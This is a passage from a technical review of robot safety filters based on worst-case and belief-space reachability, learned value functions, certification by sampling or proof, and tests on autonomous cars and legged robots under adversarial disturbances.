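An exact robust policy would never fail from its safe set, but the learned one failed against every opponent. The inequality between the two values applies only to exact solutions, not to two neural networks that each have their own errors. Hu points out that networks trained for the purely robust game have no safety guarantee, and that letting the opponent take any action at any time can make the learned safe set much smaller than the true one. A smaller set leaves the car fewer states where its fallback policy works.

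Two other causes may have contributed. Some starting states may have been outside the robust safe set, where even a perfect robust policy could lose. A car that hesitates for 10 seconds also gives its opponent more time to attack than one that crosses in 5.

The first two rows of the table suggest that the robust car's failure rate depends heavily on the particular attack. The robust car failed in 22.3 per cent of runs against the confined opponent, but in only 8.1 per cent when the same opponent was free to do more. In an exact game, extra freedom can't hurt the opponent. Here the opponent had learned to attack in the belief-space game, so neither version was the best attack on the robust car. The belief-space policy coped better with this opponent, failing in 5.7 per cent of runs compared with 22.3 per cent for the robust car, but this does not show that worst-case reachability is less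 safe in itself.

Hu's paper of June 2026 gives the same comparison, reporting that the belief-space filter was safe in 94.3 per cent of 1,000 trials and the physical one in 77.7 per cent. These are the 2023 failure rates of 5.7 and 22.3 per cent subtracted from 100. The paper also gives completion rates of 99.8 and 37.6 per cent. To within rounding, these are the 2023 time-out rates subtracted from 100, so they count failed runs as completed. If only successful crossings count, the 2023 figures give 94.1 and 15.4 per cent. The two papers therefore report a single result, and the second does not replicate the first. Hu's 20,000 further crossings, described earlier, are new, but none of them tested a robust policy.

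### One junction with a neural predictor

In the 200-variable version, which uses the Motion Transformer predictor, the car must cross a junction from the Waymo data while another car comes the other way. Hu and colleagues compared the belief-space policy with a robust policy and the standard replanning planner.

In the first run, the other car suddenly turned left. The belief-space car had predicted a possible turn by 0.3 seconds into the run and kept its speed down, so it could pass when the other car slowed to block it. The robust car also got through, but with more violent evasive moves. The replanning car crashed. In two other runs, one with a left turn and one with a merging car, the robust car overreacted and left the road, while the belief-space car reached its target. When the other car replayed its recorded, harmless path, all three policies succeeded, and the replanning car drove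 most like the human in the recording.

In other runs with a third vehicle, the belief-space car treated whichever vehicle was nearest as the adversary and still got through. These runs show that the method can run with a modern predictor, but a handful of them at one junction can't provide failure rates or establish which policy is safer in traffic.

### The charge that worst-case analysis freezes robots

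The robust car's time-outs are examples of what roboticists call the *freezing robot problem*. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) traces it partly to overly cautious predictions, in which the robot marks everywhere each person might go and the marked regions together block every path. Worst-case reachability is less cautious than such predictions, but it can still freeze a robot. In Hu and colleagues' run with nine destinations, the robust car ran out of time because the person moved to the middle of the road and left it no safe gap.

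Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou (2025) make a similar criticism in *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*. They argue that robust planning does not account for the way uncertainty in a robot's model can shrink during a mission. Their quadrotor explores only when it can verify that doing so will improve the mission and keep it safe.

Better predictions alone do not solve the problem. The 2018 paper cites earlier arguments that a robot can freeze even if it knows every pedestrian's path exactly, because it does not model how people make room for one another. A robot that assumes nobody will step aside may find no path through a dense crowd, even though people would let it pass.

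### Changing the bound during the encounter

Several methods keep the worst-case game but adjust the opponent's limits as the robot gathers evidence. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* makes this fast by adding the limits to the state as extra variables. A network learns V in advance for every combination of state and limits, so the robot only has to look up the value for the current limits. In one simulation, a vehicle fleeing a pursuer temporarily lost half its turning ability. It narrowly escaped by switching to the value for the reduced ability, while a copy that kept using the old value collided.

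Unlike the belief-space game, each calculation still treats the current limits as permanent. This mattered for the fleeing vehicle. The failure left it in a state that was already unsafe at its reduced turning ability, and it survived only because its steering recovered in time.

A robot also needs a rule for setting the limits. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) proposed the confidence tracking described earlier, which widens the predictions when the model fits a person's movements poorly. They demonstrated it with a quadcopter flying around a person.

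Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, applied this approach to a neural traffic predictor. They chose two recorded scenes where the predictor does badly, one with a U-turn from the wrong lane and one with a driver who runs a stop sign. In the U-turn scene, a self-driving car approaches at 21 m/s. With the raw predictions, it detected the danger 10 m before the stop line, but full braking at 10 m/s² takes 22 m, so it entered the junction and crashed. With confidence-adjusted predictions, it detected the danger at 52 m and stopped comfortably. The stop-sign scene ended the same way. They tuned the lowest confidence level by hand on these two scenes, so the results illustrate the mechanism but don't measure how often it works.

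*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* also addresses the missing cooperation. The robot considers whether the other driver is leading (expects the robot to give way) or following (will give way to the robot). It also estimates how closely the driver fits this model, discards improbable manoeuvres, and guards against the remaining range of controls. If the driver's behaviour stops fitting the model, the robot treats all manoeuvres as about equally likely and returns to the full worst-case set.

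In simulated roundabout merges with a cooperative driver who fitted the model, the override rate, a measure of how much the safety controller intervened, fell from 23.3 with the full set to 4.7. With a distracted driver who ignored the robot, it barely changed, at 42.1 and 41.7. Neither driver had a collision, but each figure comes from only 20 encounters, so the true collision rate could be as high as 14 per cent. A version that tracked confidence but assumed that drivers never respond to the robot had an override rate of 24.7 with the cooperative driver, no better than the full set, as the argument about cooperation would predict.

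The paper also replays 200 recorded encounters between human drivers. The adjusted set flagged fewer of them as unsafe than the full set did. But drivers entered even the smallest set, which used only the range of controls the other driver was about to use. Some of the caution therefore comes from assuming that the other driver will use those controls in the most harmful way, and predicting that range more accurately cannot remove this part of the caution.

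### Planning for an answer that will come later

A contingency planner does look ahead to what the robot will learn, in a simplified form. Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues (2023), in *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction*, have the robot prepare one plan for each possible intent θ of the other person. The robot solves:

minimise the sum over θ of b(θ) × (cost of the plan for θ), with all plans identical before the branching time

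The robot assumes it will know the person's intent by the branching time. If that time is set to the first step, the planner commits to the most likely intent. If it is set to the end, the planner never expects to learn the intent. Peters and colleagues estimate the branching time during the drive. For each intent, they predict how the robot's belief would change if the person followed that intent and find when the robot would be about 96 per cent sure. They then use the latest of these times.

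The simulations covered a jaywalking pedestrian and a motorway overtaking manoeuvre, with 70 starting positions and five levels of predictability in human movement. The planner that committed to one intent failed much more often than the contingency planner, which failed in fewer than 1 per cent of runs. The planner that never expected to learn also failed in fewer than 1 per cent, but it braked harder and scored worse on the planning objective. Anticipating information again made the robot more efficient but not clearly safer. The simulated people pursued their own goals and did not try to cause a collision, so the results do not cover a deceptive opponent.

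A robot may learn different people's intentions at different times. Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026), in *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games*, give each person a separate branching time. In 100 simulated crossings with two pedestrians, one behind the other, the success rate rose from 66 to 94 per cent. Both methods succeeded in 62 of the crossings, so the new one failed in four where the old one had succeeded. In some failures the robot stopped and could not find a way past, and in others the solver had not converged and the robot came too close to someone.

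### When the opponent does something unexpected

The opposite objection is that a bound based on a belief fails exactly when it is needed, because the narrower bound leaves out the unpredicted human actions that engineers worry about. There is strong evidence for this. In both crossing tests, the belief-space car failed more often when the opponent violated the hypothesis. In the 2021 paper on leading and following drivers, the robot collided with the distracted driver in a quarter of the encounters when its check on its own confidence was removed.

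Restoring that check eliminated those collisions, but such a check can widen the bound only after surprising behaviour has begun. It helps with a driver who is visibly distracted for several seconds, but much less with one who behaves normally until the last moment, as a deceptive opponent would. By then the robot may already have left the robust safe set.

Worst-case reachability and belief-based methods both depend on bounds that can be broken. A sprinter can break an assumed speed limit of 2 m/s, just as a disguised rider can break an inferred control bound. The inferred bound is easier to break, because an opponent can do so with an action the engineer already knew was possible, whereas a limit based on physical ability fails only if the engineer misjudged what people can do. The designer chooses how much of this risk to accept by setting the threshold ε.

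The case for the belief-space game is strongest when delays cause serious problems and people have little reason to deceive the robot. When an opponent may be hostile, or a single failure would be intolerable, the exact results favour the robust policy, provided the task allows the robot to be slow. The table lists what each method requires.

| Method | Assumption about the opponent | Guarantee | Cost |
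|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case reachability, exact | Every action lies in a fixed set | No failure from the safe set | Slow or frozen robots; a grid for about six variables at most |
| Worst-case reachability, learned | The same | None without further checks | Training errors; in the 18-variable test, time-outs in half the runs or more |
| Parameter-conditioned sets | The present limits will not change | No failure while the limits hold, if the solution is exact | Advance training for every limit; no preparation for a sudden change |
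| Confidence-aware human models | The person fits the model, or departs from it early enough for the robot to notice | None that lasts through changes in the bound | A model of human behaviour; a delay before the bound widens |
| Contingency games | The person has one of a few known aims, which becomes clear by the branching time | None that lasts beyond the current plan | A new game to solve at every step; an estimate of the branching time |
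| Belief-space game, exact | Every action lies in the inferred control bound | No failure from a safe set at least as large as the robust one | A threshold to choose; extra variables for the belief |
| Belief-space game, learned | The same | None without further checks | Training with the predictor in the loop; many failures if a deceptive opponent leaves the bound |

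## What can be guaranteed when the value function is only learned?

A learned V can have the wrong sign, so a filter that relies on it alone may let the robot enter a state it cannot escape. Engineers therefore add checks, which differ in what they guarantee. A *worst-case guarantee* covers every action the adversary can take within its assumed limits. A *statistical guarantee* bounds the share of runs that fail when the starting states come from a known distribution and the adversary follows a known policy. An *empirical result* is only a count of failures in tests. For example, Hsu and colleagues achieved failure-free runs by tuning the threshold of the race car's filter by hand.

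### Checking each decision against every disturbance

To get a worst-case guarantee for the race car, Hsu and colleagues use the learned fallback policy only to propose manoeuvres. They call it an "untrusted oracle". Before the car applies a control from the task policy, a program tests whether the car could still keep itself safe afterwards:

1. It simulates one step with the task policy's control and then H steps with the learned fallback policy, all without disturbances. This gives a planned path.
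2. It computes a tracking controller that steers the car back towards this path after a disturbance.
3. For each step, it computes a set containing every state the car could be in under any allowed disturbance.
4. It allows the task policy's control only if none of these sets touches the failure set and the tracking controller stays within the car's steering and acceleration limits.

If the test fails, the car follows the tracking controller from the last plan that passed.

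Let R be the set of possible deviations from the path at one step, and D the set of allowed disturbances. The set for the next step is:

A R ⊕ B D ⊕ E

A describes how the tracking controller changes an existing deviation, and B turns disturbances into new deviations. E covers the error from treating the motion near the path as linear. ⊕ means adding every element of one set to every element of the other.

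Without tracking, the sideways drift of 0.01 m per step described earlier takes the car to the road's edge in 50 steps. If the tracking controller removes a fifth of the deviation at each step, a maximum deviation of r becomes 0.8r + 0.01 after one step, and it never grows beyond 0.05 m.

As in training, a poor fallback policy only makes the filter too cautious, but a poor adversary would make it unsafe, so the program accounts for every disturbance instead of simulating the learned adversary.

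With a lookahead of 50 steps, or five seconds, this filter kept the car safe in 100 per cent of runs against the worst-case disturbance from the grid solution. The rate was 99 per cent for a filter that simulated only the learned adversary, and 94 per cent, as given earlier, for the sign of the critic. The first filter was moderately more cautious than the second. It overrode the task policy about as often as the critic with the hand-tuned threshold did, while the second filter's override rate was lower and close to that of the exact solution.

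Hsu and colleagues prove that after a plan passes the test, the car stays safe for at least H + 1 steps under every allowed disturbance. Each new pass restarts the count. If every later test fails, the car finishes its last certified plan and has only the learned policy left. An engineer can make the guarantee permanent by requiring each plan to end in a set of states from which the robot is known to be able to stay safe.

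The proof requires a true bound on the linearisation error E. In the experiments, Hsu and colleagues allowed for this error by enlarging the disturbance bound by 5 per cent, so the guarantee holds there only if 5 per cent was enough. Like other forward reachability methods, this one works better for small disturbances than for opponents with many options. Over five seconds, the reachable sets for a pedestrian could cover the whole road, even if the car could avoid the person by choosing a new manoeuvre later.

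### Certifying a safe set by sampling

Engineers can also test the learned safe set before the robot goes into use. The learned policy should keep the robot safe from any state that the learned V marks as safe, and simulation can show whether it does. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, simulate the policy from N randomly chosen states that V marks as safe, find the failing state with the highest V, and raise the threshold for counting a state as safe to that value. They repeat this with new samples until one produces no failures.

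One test used a simulated car whose network was deliberately trained for only 8,000 training rounds instead of 100,000. With 75,683 states per sample, the procedure took four rounds and raised the threshold to 0.37 m, more than the 0.25 m radius of the obstacle the car had to avoid. The threshold has to exceed the value of every failing state in the sample, so a single failing state can rule out many that don't fail.

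Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, therefore allow some failures. If k of the N runs fail, they certify that at most a share ε of the set is unsafe, for any ε that satisfies:

sum over i from 0 to k of C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. The left-hand side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the true share of failing states were ε. The *confidence parameter* β is the largest probability the engineer will accept of getting a false certificate from an unusually lucky sample.

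If none of the runs fails, only the first term remains, and the condition becomes (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β. For 20,000 runs and β = 10⁻⁵:

ε = 1 − (10⁻⁵)^(1/20,000) ≈ 0.00058

The engineer can therefore certify a failure probability of at most about 0.06 per cent for a starting state drawn from the same distribution. The probability that an unlucky sample has made this claim false is at most one in 100,000.

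Greater confidence requires few extra runs. With β = 10⁻¹⁶, the same 20,000 runs still certify a failure probability of at most 0.18 per cent. Lowering that bound requires many more runs, and certifying one in a million at β = 10⁻⁵ takes 11.5 million without a failure. A small β also lets the engineer try several thresholds on the same sample, because trying 100 of them raises the risk of a false certificate at most a hundredfold.

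Allowing failures can make the certified set much larger. Lin and Bansal tested a system of three cars with nine state variables. Allowing 731 failures in nearly 3.7 million runs lowered the certified safety level from 99.999 per cent to 99.974 per cent and increased the certified volume by about 45 per cent. They also proved that conformal prediction leads to the same formula.

These simulations include no disturbance, and Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work. To certify a robot that faces an opponent, the engineer also has to decide how the simulated opponent behaves.

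### Certifying a filter when inference can fail

Hu's 2026 paper applies this method to the belief-space filter at the crossing. The certificate doesn't need the inference hypothesis, because it depends only on whether the car fails, whatever the cause. Each sampled starting state includes the car's belief as well as the physical state, and has a learned V of at least 0.1. In each 10-second run, the person follows the same trained adversarial policy.

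Direct certification uses the 20,000 simulated crossings described earlier, of which 438 failed. This result certifies a safety level of 97.34 per cent at β = 10⁻⁵. Raising the threshold on V to 0.7 increases the level to 98.7 per cent, but it also shrinks the safe set everywhere, including where the car's inference works well.

Hu instead excludes starting states where the inference is likely to fail. A classifier, trained on a million simulated starts, predicts whether the person's actions will stay inside the inferred control bound throughout the run. The *trusted inference region* contains the states where V is at least 0.1 and the classifier predicts that they will. Certifying only this region gives a better result with the same number of runs:

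| | Direct certification | Trusted inference region |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 20,000 runs | 438 | 107 |
| Failures with wrong inference | 338 | 101 |
| Failures with correct inference | 100 | 6 |
| Certified safety level | 97.34% | 99.21% |

Inference was still wrong in 101 of the 107 remaining failures. Failures with correct inference also fell, from 100 to 6, so the classifier seems to exclude some states that are dangerous for other reasons.

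The car applies the *rejection rule* at the start of an encounter. If its state and belief lie inside the trusted region, it uses the filter. Otherwise, it returns control to a human driver or switches to a more cautious filter certified for that state. For encounters longer than 10 seconds, the car can repeat the check as it drives. The classifier rejected 4.67 per cent of the test states. Direct certification rejects many more states because it needs a much higher threshold on V to reach the same safety level.

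The 99.21 per cent figure does not include what happens after a rejection. A driver who suddenly gets control when someone is already in the road may have little time to react.

The certificate also assumes that the opponent's policy stays fixed and that the filter doesn't change the distribution of encounters. Hu acknowledges that the second assumption may fail when the car's actions influence people. For example, pedestrians who learn that these cars always give way may step out more boldly.

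### What a sampled certificate is worth against an adversary

The 99.21 per cent is an average over starting states, so it doesn't limit the risk from any particular one. An adversary who can choose the starting state can look for a failing state and start every encounter there.

The certificate still gives some protection if the adversary has only limited influence over where encounters start. If no group of starting states is more than ten times as common on the road as in the sample, the certified limit on failures rises at most tenfold, from 0.79 to 7.9 per cent.

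The certificate no longer applies if the opponent changes strategy. Hu argues that testing against a strong adversary is still useful, because a less aggressive opponent will usually cause no more failures. This is reasonable for ordinary pedestrians, but the tested adversary is only an approximation of the worst one. An attacker could train a new policy against the finished car, which is how the search beat the learned defender in the earlier pursuit game. If one opponent in ten used an untested strategy, the best available upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.9 × 0.79 + 0.1 × 100, or about 10.7 per cent.

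An engineer can repeat the 20,000 runs with other opponent policies, but the result covers only the policies tested. Sampling is therefore better for estimating how often a network's errors matter in ordinary use than for ruling out a deliberate attack.

### Training the network to err on the safe side

If a network's errors always made V too low, the robot would be too cautious but never unsafe. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, train a network towards this goal. Let W(x, τ) be its output in state x with τ seconds remaining. W is a *subsolution* if it meets two conditions:

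W ≤ g everywhere, and max over u of ∇W·f − ∂W/∂τ ≥ 0 wherever W ≥ 0

The second condition means that the robot has a control that keeps W from falling. If W starts at or above zero, W and the margin g therefore both stay at or above zero.

For the robot braking at 4 m/s² on a level floor, the true value is p − s²/8. The value for the worst slope, p − s²/6, is a subsolution here because it rises under full braking. It classifies fewer states as safe than the true value does. The function p − s²/10 would classify too many states as safe, but it fails the second condition because at 6 m/s it falls at 1.2 m/s even under full braking.

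Jang and Xiao define the network's output as the margin minus a non-negative amount, so the first condition holds apart from a small smoothing error. Training rewards high values of W and penalises violations of the second condition. The program also searches for the worst violations and adds them to the training data.

DeepReach, by contrast, trains a network to satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi equation exactly. Jang and Xiao prove that this can overestimate safety. In a game without disturbances, a function can have the right values at the end of the horizon and satisfy the equation at almost every point, yet still be higher than the true value function.

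For example, suppose a robot will pass a post in τ seconds. It can move sideways at 1 m/s and must be at least 1 m from the centre line when it passes. If it is now y metres from the centre line, its best possible margin at the post is |y| + τ − 1. The equation requires W to change at the same rate with y, ignoring the sign, as with τ. The function 3τ − 3|y| − 1 also satisfies this, and it equals the correct function where |y| = τ/2. A network could therefore learn the wrong function within τ/2 metres of the centre line and the right one elsewhere. Half a second before the post, a robot on the centre line would get a value of +0.5 m instead of −0.5 m. The learned function violates the equation only where its slope changes abruptly, and random training points almost never fall there.

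Jang and Xiao's network uses only nearby obstacles as input, so it doesn't need retraining when the layout changes. They tested it on a simulated car with at most six obstacles close enough to matter. In nine kinds of layout, the network never labelled an unsafe state as safe, within the accuracy of the grid solution, and the car never collided. The network found 96.7 to 99.9 per cent of the true safe set. Each of six other methods labelled unsafe states as safe, led to collisions, or did both. When Jang and Xiao trained their network only on the exact equation, it missed slightly less of the safe set, but the car collided in up to 0.14 per cent of runs.

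Errors remained in more crowded scenes. In one, the network wrongly labelled 784 grid points safe. All of them were outside the range of situations covered in training, which a check at run time can flag. On a quadrotor with ten state variables, the collision rate was 0.004 to 0.16 per cent, compared with 0.10 to 13.2 per cent for DeepReach networks trained separately for each scene. Among dense obstacles, however, the network found only 79 per cent of the reference safe set.

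Jang and Xiao don't claim a formal guarantee, because training only encourages the second condition and doesn't enforce it everywhere. Their analysis also doesn't include an adversary. But their method works well with Lin and Bansal's sampling-based correction. When they applied it to all the methods, their network still covered 90 per cent of the safe set in the cluttered car scenes, while the six others covered at most 75 per cent.

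### Certifying a region around one simulated run

Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, certify whole regions for a robot that must reach a target under bounded disturbances. They first learn a discounted reach-avoid value:

V(x) = max over u, min over d, of min{ g(x), max{ ℓ(x), γ V(f(x, u, d)) } }

The exact V has the right sign for any γ between 0 and 1, as in the earlier safety equation that multiplies future margins by γ. V is positive precisely where the robot can reach the target safely.

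If γ is small enough, V is also *Lipschitz continuous*, which means it can change only by a limited amount over a given distance. The ordinary reach-avoid value can jump. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a system can reach its target from any position just below 0.5, but at 0.5 the worst disturbance can hold it in place forever. A function without such jumps is easier for a network to learn.

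The network can still be wrong, so Li and colleagues check its safe set after training. One of their two methods uses the Lipschitz constant of the motion, which limits how fast nearby trajectories can separate. Suppose the distance between two trajectories with the same controls and disturbances grows by at most 1 per cent per step. If they start 0.1 m apart, they are at most 0.27 m apart after 100 steps. If a simulated run has more clearance than this, plus an allowance for differences between disturbances, then every start within 0.1 m of its starting point is also safe. If the distance could grow by 10 per cent per step, the limit after 100 steps would be over a kilometre, which is too large to be useful. The other method uses second-order cone programming, a form of convex optimisation.

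Both methods give a worst-case guarantee for every state in the certified region. The *ISAACS* check covers one starting state at a time, whereas a certified region can also allow for a small error in the robot's estimate of its position.

Li and colleagues tested their approach on two small drones racing towards a gate, a problem with 12 state variables. In a physical experiment, the learned policy safely overtook the other drone. The guarantee assumes that the other drone's acceleration differs from its modelled value by at most 0.1 m/s², a tenth of what each drone can apply along each axis, so it does not cover a drone that manoeuvres much harder to block the way.

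### Proving a limit on the network's error

Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, prove how far a network's value can be from the true one. Suppose the network is within ε₁ of g everywhere at the final time T and violates the Hamilton–Jacobi equation by at most ε₂ at every state and time. Then at time t:

|learned V − true V| ≤ ε₁ + ε₂(T − t)

Accepting only states where the learned V exceeds this limit gives a worst-case guarantee over that horizon, because the equation includes both the robot's control and the adversary's disturbance.

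Random samples can't establish ε₂, because they can miss narrow regions with large errors, like the one along the centre line in the post example. Solanki and colleagues instead use dReal, a program that searches for a state and time where the error exceeds the chosen limit. It either proves that the limit holds everywhere or returns a possible counterexample, which may be a false alarm. After each counterexample, Solanki and colleagues train the network further on points near it.

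They demonstrated the method on a point that moves along a line, with its acceleration controlled directly and no disturbance. The network had a single layer of 16 neurons. Proving a total error limit of 0.30 took 23 minutes. When they lowered the limit to 0.27, the solver found a counterexample in 22 seconds, and after more training it proved the new limit in 46 minutes. The lowest limit they could prove was 0.243, which took another 92 minutes. This limit is still large, since g never falls below −0.5 in this example.

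The method currently works only for small networks, because larger ones make the solver's formulas more complex. For comparison, the race car's critic in *ISAACS* has three layers of 128 neurons. When a network is too large to verify, Solanki and colleagues suggest using the largest error found in tests as ε₂. The same theorem then gives a threshold for V, but there is no proof that the error is never larger at untested states.

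## How do the resulting robots fare against people and physical disturbances?

Every certificate described so far depends on a simulator or a motion model. On real robots, feet slip, motors are imperfect and sensor readings arrive late, and the people nearby do not follow a simulated policy. Several groups have tested learned safety policies under these conditions. Most used four-legged robots, which fall easily and take about 36 state variables to describe, and one used a full-size car.

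### A simulated match before each action

The filter in *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) simulates a short match before it accepts an action from the task policy. In the match, the robot applies that action once and then follows its learned fallback policy while a learned adversary pushes and pulls it. If the robot reaches a stable four-legged stance without falling, it wins and the filter allows the action; otherwise, the fallback policy takes over. Each match covers three seconds, and an ordinary processor core can simulate about 3.5 matches per second.

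A fall in simulation proves that some allowed disturbance would defeat the fallback policy, provided the simulator is accurate. A win by the robot proves much less, because a better adversary might have beaten it.

The stable stance matters because it stops the filter from approving an action that leads to a fall just after the match ends. In simulation, Nguyen and colleagues shortened the matches to a tenth of a second. The robot still never fell, although the filter intervened more often. When they required only that the robot not fall during the match, the robot fell more often with short matches than it did using the task policy without a filter.

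### Pulling the robot with a rope

Nguyen and colleagues tested two quadrupeds, a Ghost Robotics Spirit S40 and a Unitree Go2, which had to walk to a goal without cameras. In training, the ground was flat and the adversary could apply up to 50 N to the torso, about the weight of a 5 kg bag. In the physical test, a person pulled on a rope tied to the torso, and a force gauge gave a warning at 80 and 100 per cent of the limit. A separate test used a 15-degree slope and two foam mounds up to 15 cm high, which the training had not included. The S40 walked ten times in each test with each controller:

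| S40 controller | Rope: runs without a fall | Rope: pulls withstood | Terrain: runs without a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gameplay filter | 7 of 10 | 53 of 56 | 10 of 10 |
| Filter using only the critic | 4 of 10 | 22 of 28 | 5 of 10 |
| Task policy alone | 0 of 10 | 6 of 16 | 5 of 10 |

With only ten runs, the difference between seven and four safe runs could easily be due to chance, but the terrain result would arise by chance only about once in 30 comparisons. The pulls also differed between controllers, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating the figures as a precise comparison.

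With the gameplay filter, the robot fell three times, each time in a run where the force had exceeded 50 N, in one case by less than 3 N. On the rough ground, the robot took two and a half times as long to reach the goal with the filter as it did in the successful runs without one.

On the Go2, the filter prevented a fall in eight of ten runs, compared with seven for the manufacturer's walking controller. Both survived all five of their runs with pulls of at most 50 N. Without the filter, the simple task policy fell in all ten of its runs. The filter therefore made it about as robust as a commercial controller, but this test does not show that it did better.

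In another test on the S40, Nguyen and colleagues measured the strongest pull each policy withstood. The policy from adversarial training withstood at least 100 N from every direction they tried, while one trained against random forces withstood as little as 43 N from one side. A robot holding a fixed crouch withstood at least 140 N, but it had to stay in place.

A person pulling a rope can produce only some of the disturbances available to the adversary. In simulation, the adversary chooses a new force, direction and point of contact at every step. A person pulls from one attachment point, cannot push with a rope, and is unlikely to time a pull to the moment a foot leaves the ground. Fifty pulls without a fall would therefore not prove that the robot withstands every force up to 50 N, although a single fall under an allowed force would disprove it. The fifty pulls would show that the simulator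 represents the motors and the floor well enough for pulls of that kind. The hand-pulled test of MAGICS by Wang and colleagues has the same limitation.

### An attacker trained against the finished filter

Nguyen and colleagues looked for stronger attacks in simulation by fixing each controller and training a new adversary to beat it, still within the 50 N limit. They then played 1,000 games from the same starting states. With the gameplay filter, the robot stayed up in 84 to 89 per cent of games under random forces, 35 to 45 per cent against adversaries trained to beat other controllers, and 3 per cent against the adversary trained to beat the gameplay filter.

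Some of those starting states may be impossible for any controller to recover from. Even so, the result shows that the rope test could establish little about the worst case.

Even an adversary trained to beat a particular filter may miss good attacks. In the same games, the filter that used only the critic survived 44 per cent of games against the adversary trained to beat it, but only 10 per cent against the one trained to beat the gameplay filter. Testing each filter only against its own adversary would have made the critic filter look far safer than it was.

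Nguyen and colleagues defend worst-case standards by pointing out that nobody certifies a lift for 95 per cent of loads up to 300 kg. Their filter does not yet meet such a standard, and they advise against relying on it alone where a failure would be unacceptable.

### Replacing the hard switch with a smaller correction

A gameplay filter, like the switching filter described earlier, either accepts the task policy's action or replaces it completely. If the task policy keeps heading for danger, the robot can end up switching rapidly back and forth. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, use the learned critic to make a smaller correction. At each step, their filter picks the control u closest to the task policy's choice that satisfies:

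min over d of Q(x, u, d) ≥ β(V(x))

The function β sets how much of the present value the robot must keep after one step. It increases with V, starts at β(0) = 0, and never exceeds V. With β(V) = 0.9V, for example, V may fall by at most a tenth per step. This is a discrete-time *control barrier function* (CBF), a standard tool for smooth filtering. Oh and colleagues call their version a robust Q-CBF.

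Suppose a robot is moving at 6 m/s towards the wall on the worst slope, and its filter checks ten times per second with β(V) = 0.9V. At 14 m from the wall, the filter requires hardly any braking. At 12 m it requires about 1 m/s², at 10 m about 2, at 8 m about 3, and at 6 m the full 4 m/s². A switching filter would let the robot coast until it was close to 6 m from the wall, then make it brake as hard as possible.

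Most CBF methods need the equations of motion to predict how a control will change V. The critic scores each combination of state, control and disturbance, so the filter can compare controls without those equations. Oh and colleagues prove that, with the exact V and Q, at least one control satisfies the condition whenever the robot is in the safe set, and that meeting the condition keeps the robot there against every allowed disturbance. The fallback control always satisfies the condition because it keeps V from falling.

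The filter also has to find the worst disturbance for each control it considers. The adversary from the original training is unreliable here because it learned to attack the fallback policy, not the mixture of controls the filter applies. Oh and colleagues therefore train it further against many different robot policies. They prove only local robustness for the learned version. If no small change to the adversary network would make its attacks worse for the robot, a control that passes the test against that network also passes against slightly different ones.

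In simulation, the Q-CBF filter kept a Go2 robot safe in all 50 trials under forces of up to 50 N, compared with 38 per cent of trials for the switching filter and 16 per cent for the task policy alone. The switching filter intervened late, which made errors in the networks more harmful, and its abrupt changes kept the robot from walking forward. But the disturbances came from the same adversary network that the Q-CBF filter uses, so the filter could predict each one exactly. The test didn't include a new adversary trained against the finished filter, whereas Nguyen and colleagues' test did. Even against this adversary, 50 safe runs are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 6 per cent.

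Small corrections also matter to people who share control with a filter. *Safety with Agency* (2025) tested an earlier Q-CBF, without disturbances, with 83 drivers in a racing simulator. The drivers felt more in control and more comfortable than with a conventional filter, and the Q-CBF was at least as robust.

### Staying safe after reaching the goal

The ordinary reach-avoid game ends when the robot reaches its target, so a robot can win by jumping across a gap even if it then falls on landing. *Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) extends the Q-CBF to prevent this. The method first computes a *stay value*, which identifies the part of the target where the robot can remain safe indefinitely. This part becomes the target of a second game, in which entering the rest of the original target counts as a failure. The filter enforces the reach-avoid value before landing and the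 stay value afterwards.

They had a Go2 cross a gap of 25 cm. In simulation, an adversary applied forces of up to 30 N, and each filter had 1,000 attempts:

| Filter | No failure | Reached the far side | Crossed and stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids failure only | 85.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary reach-avoid | 63.4% | 87.4% | 63.3% |
| Reach, then stay | 86.9% | 89.7% | 86.9% |

In simulation, the new filter got far more robots across the gap without making them less safe, but about one in eight still failed. A physical Go2 with this filter also jumped the gap, landed and stayed upright, which shows that the behaviour can carry over from simulation.

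### One certificate for different levels of grip

A car has less grip on a wet road than on a dry one, so V has to change with the surface. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026) extends the parameter-conditioned approach described earlier by training one network for a range of conditions. The network's inputs are the car's state, the road edges over the next 254 m, the friction coefficient (from 0.4 to 2.0), and a number between 0 and 1 that scales the disturbance. The adversary can twist the car or shift it sideways within the limits set by that number. *One Filter to Deploy Them All* (2024) had already used one learned filter for a quadruped among obstacles and on terrain it had not seen.

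The filter resembles a Q-CBF, but it uses a vehicle model to predict the next state. At each step, it checks 129 controls and, among those that keep V high enough, applies the one closest to the driver's command. If none do, a learned recovery policy takes over.

In simulations on 11 tracks that the network had not seen in training, a deliberately poor controller left the road in every run without a filter but never with one. The average speed was 13.07 m/s, compared with 13.16 m/s for networks trained separately on each track. The car also stayed on the road at every friction level tested, as long as the filter had the correct friction coefficient. A network trained only for a coefficient of 0.92 failed in every run at 0.4 and 0.6.

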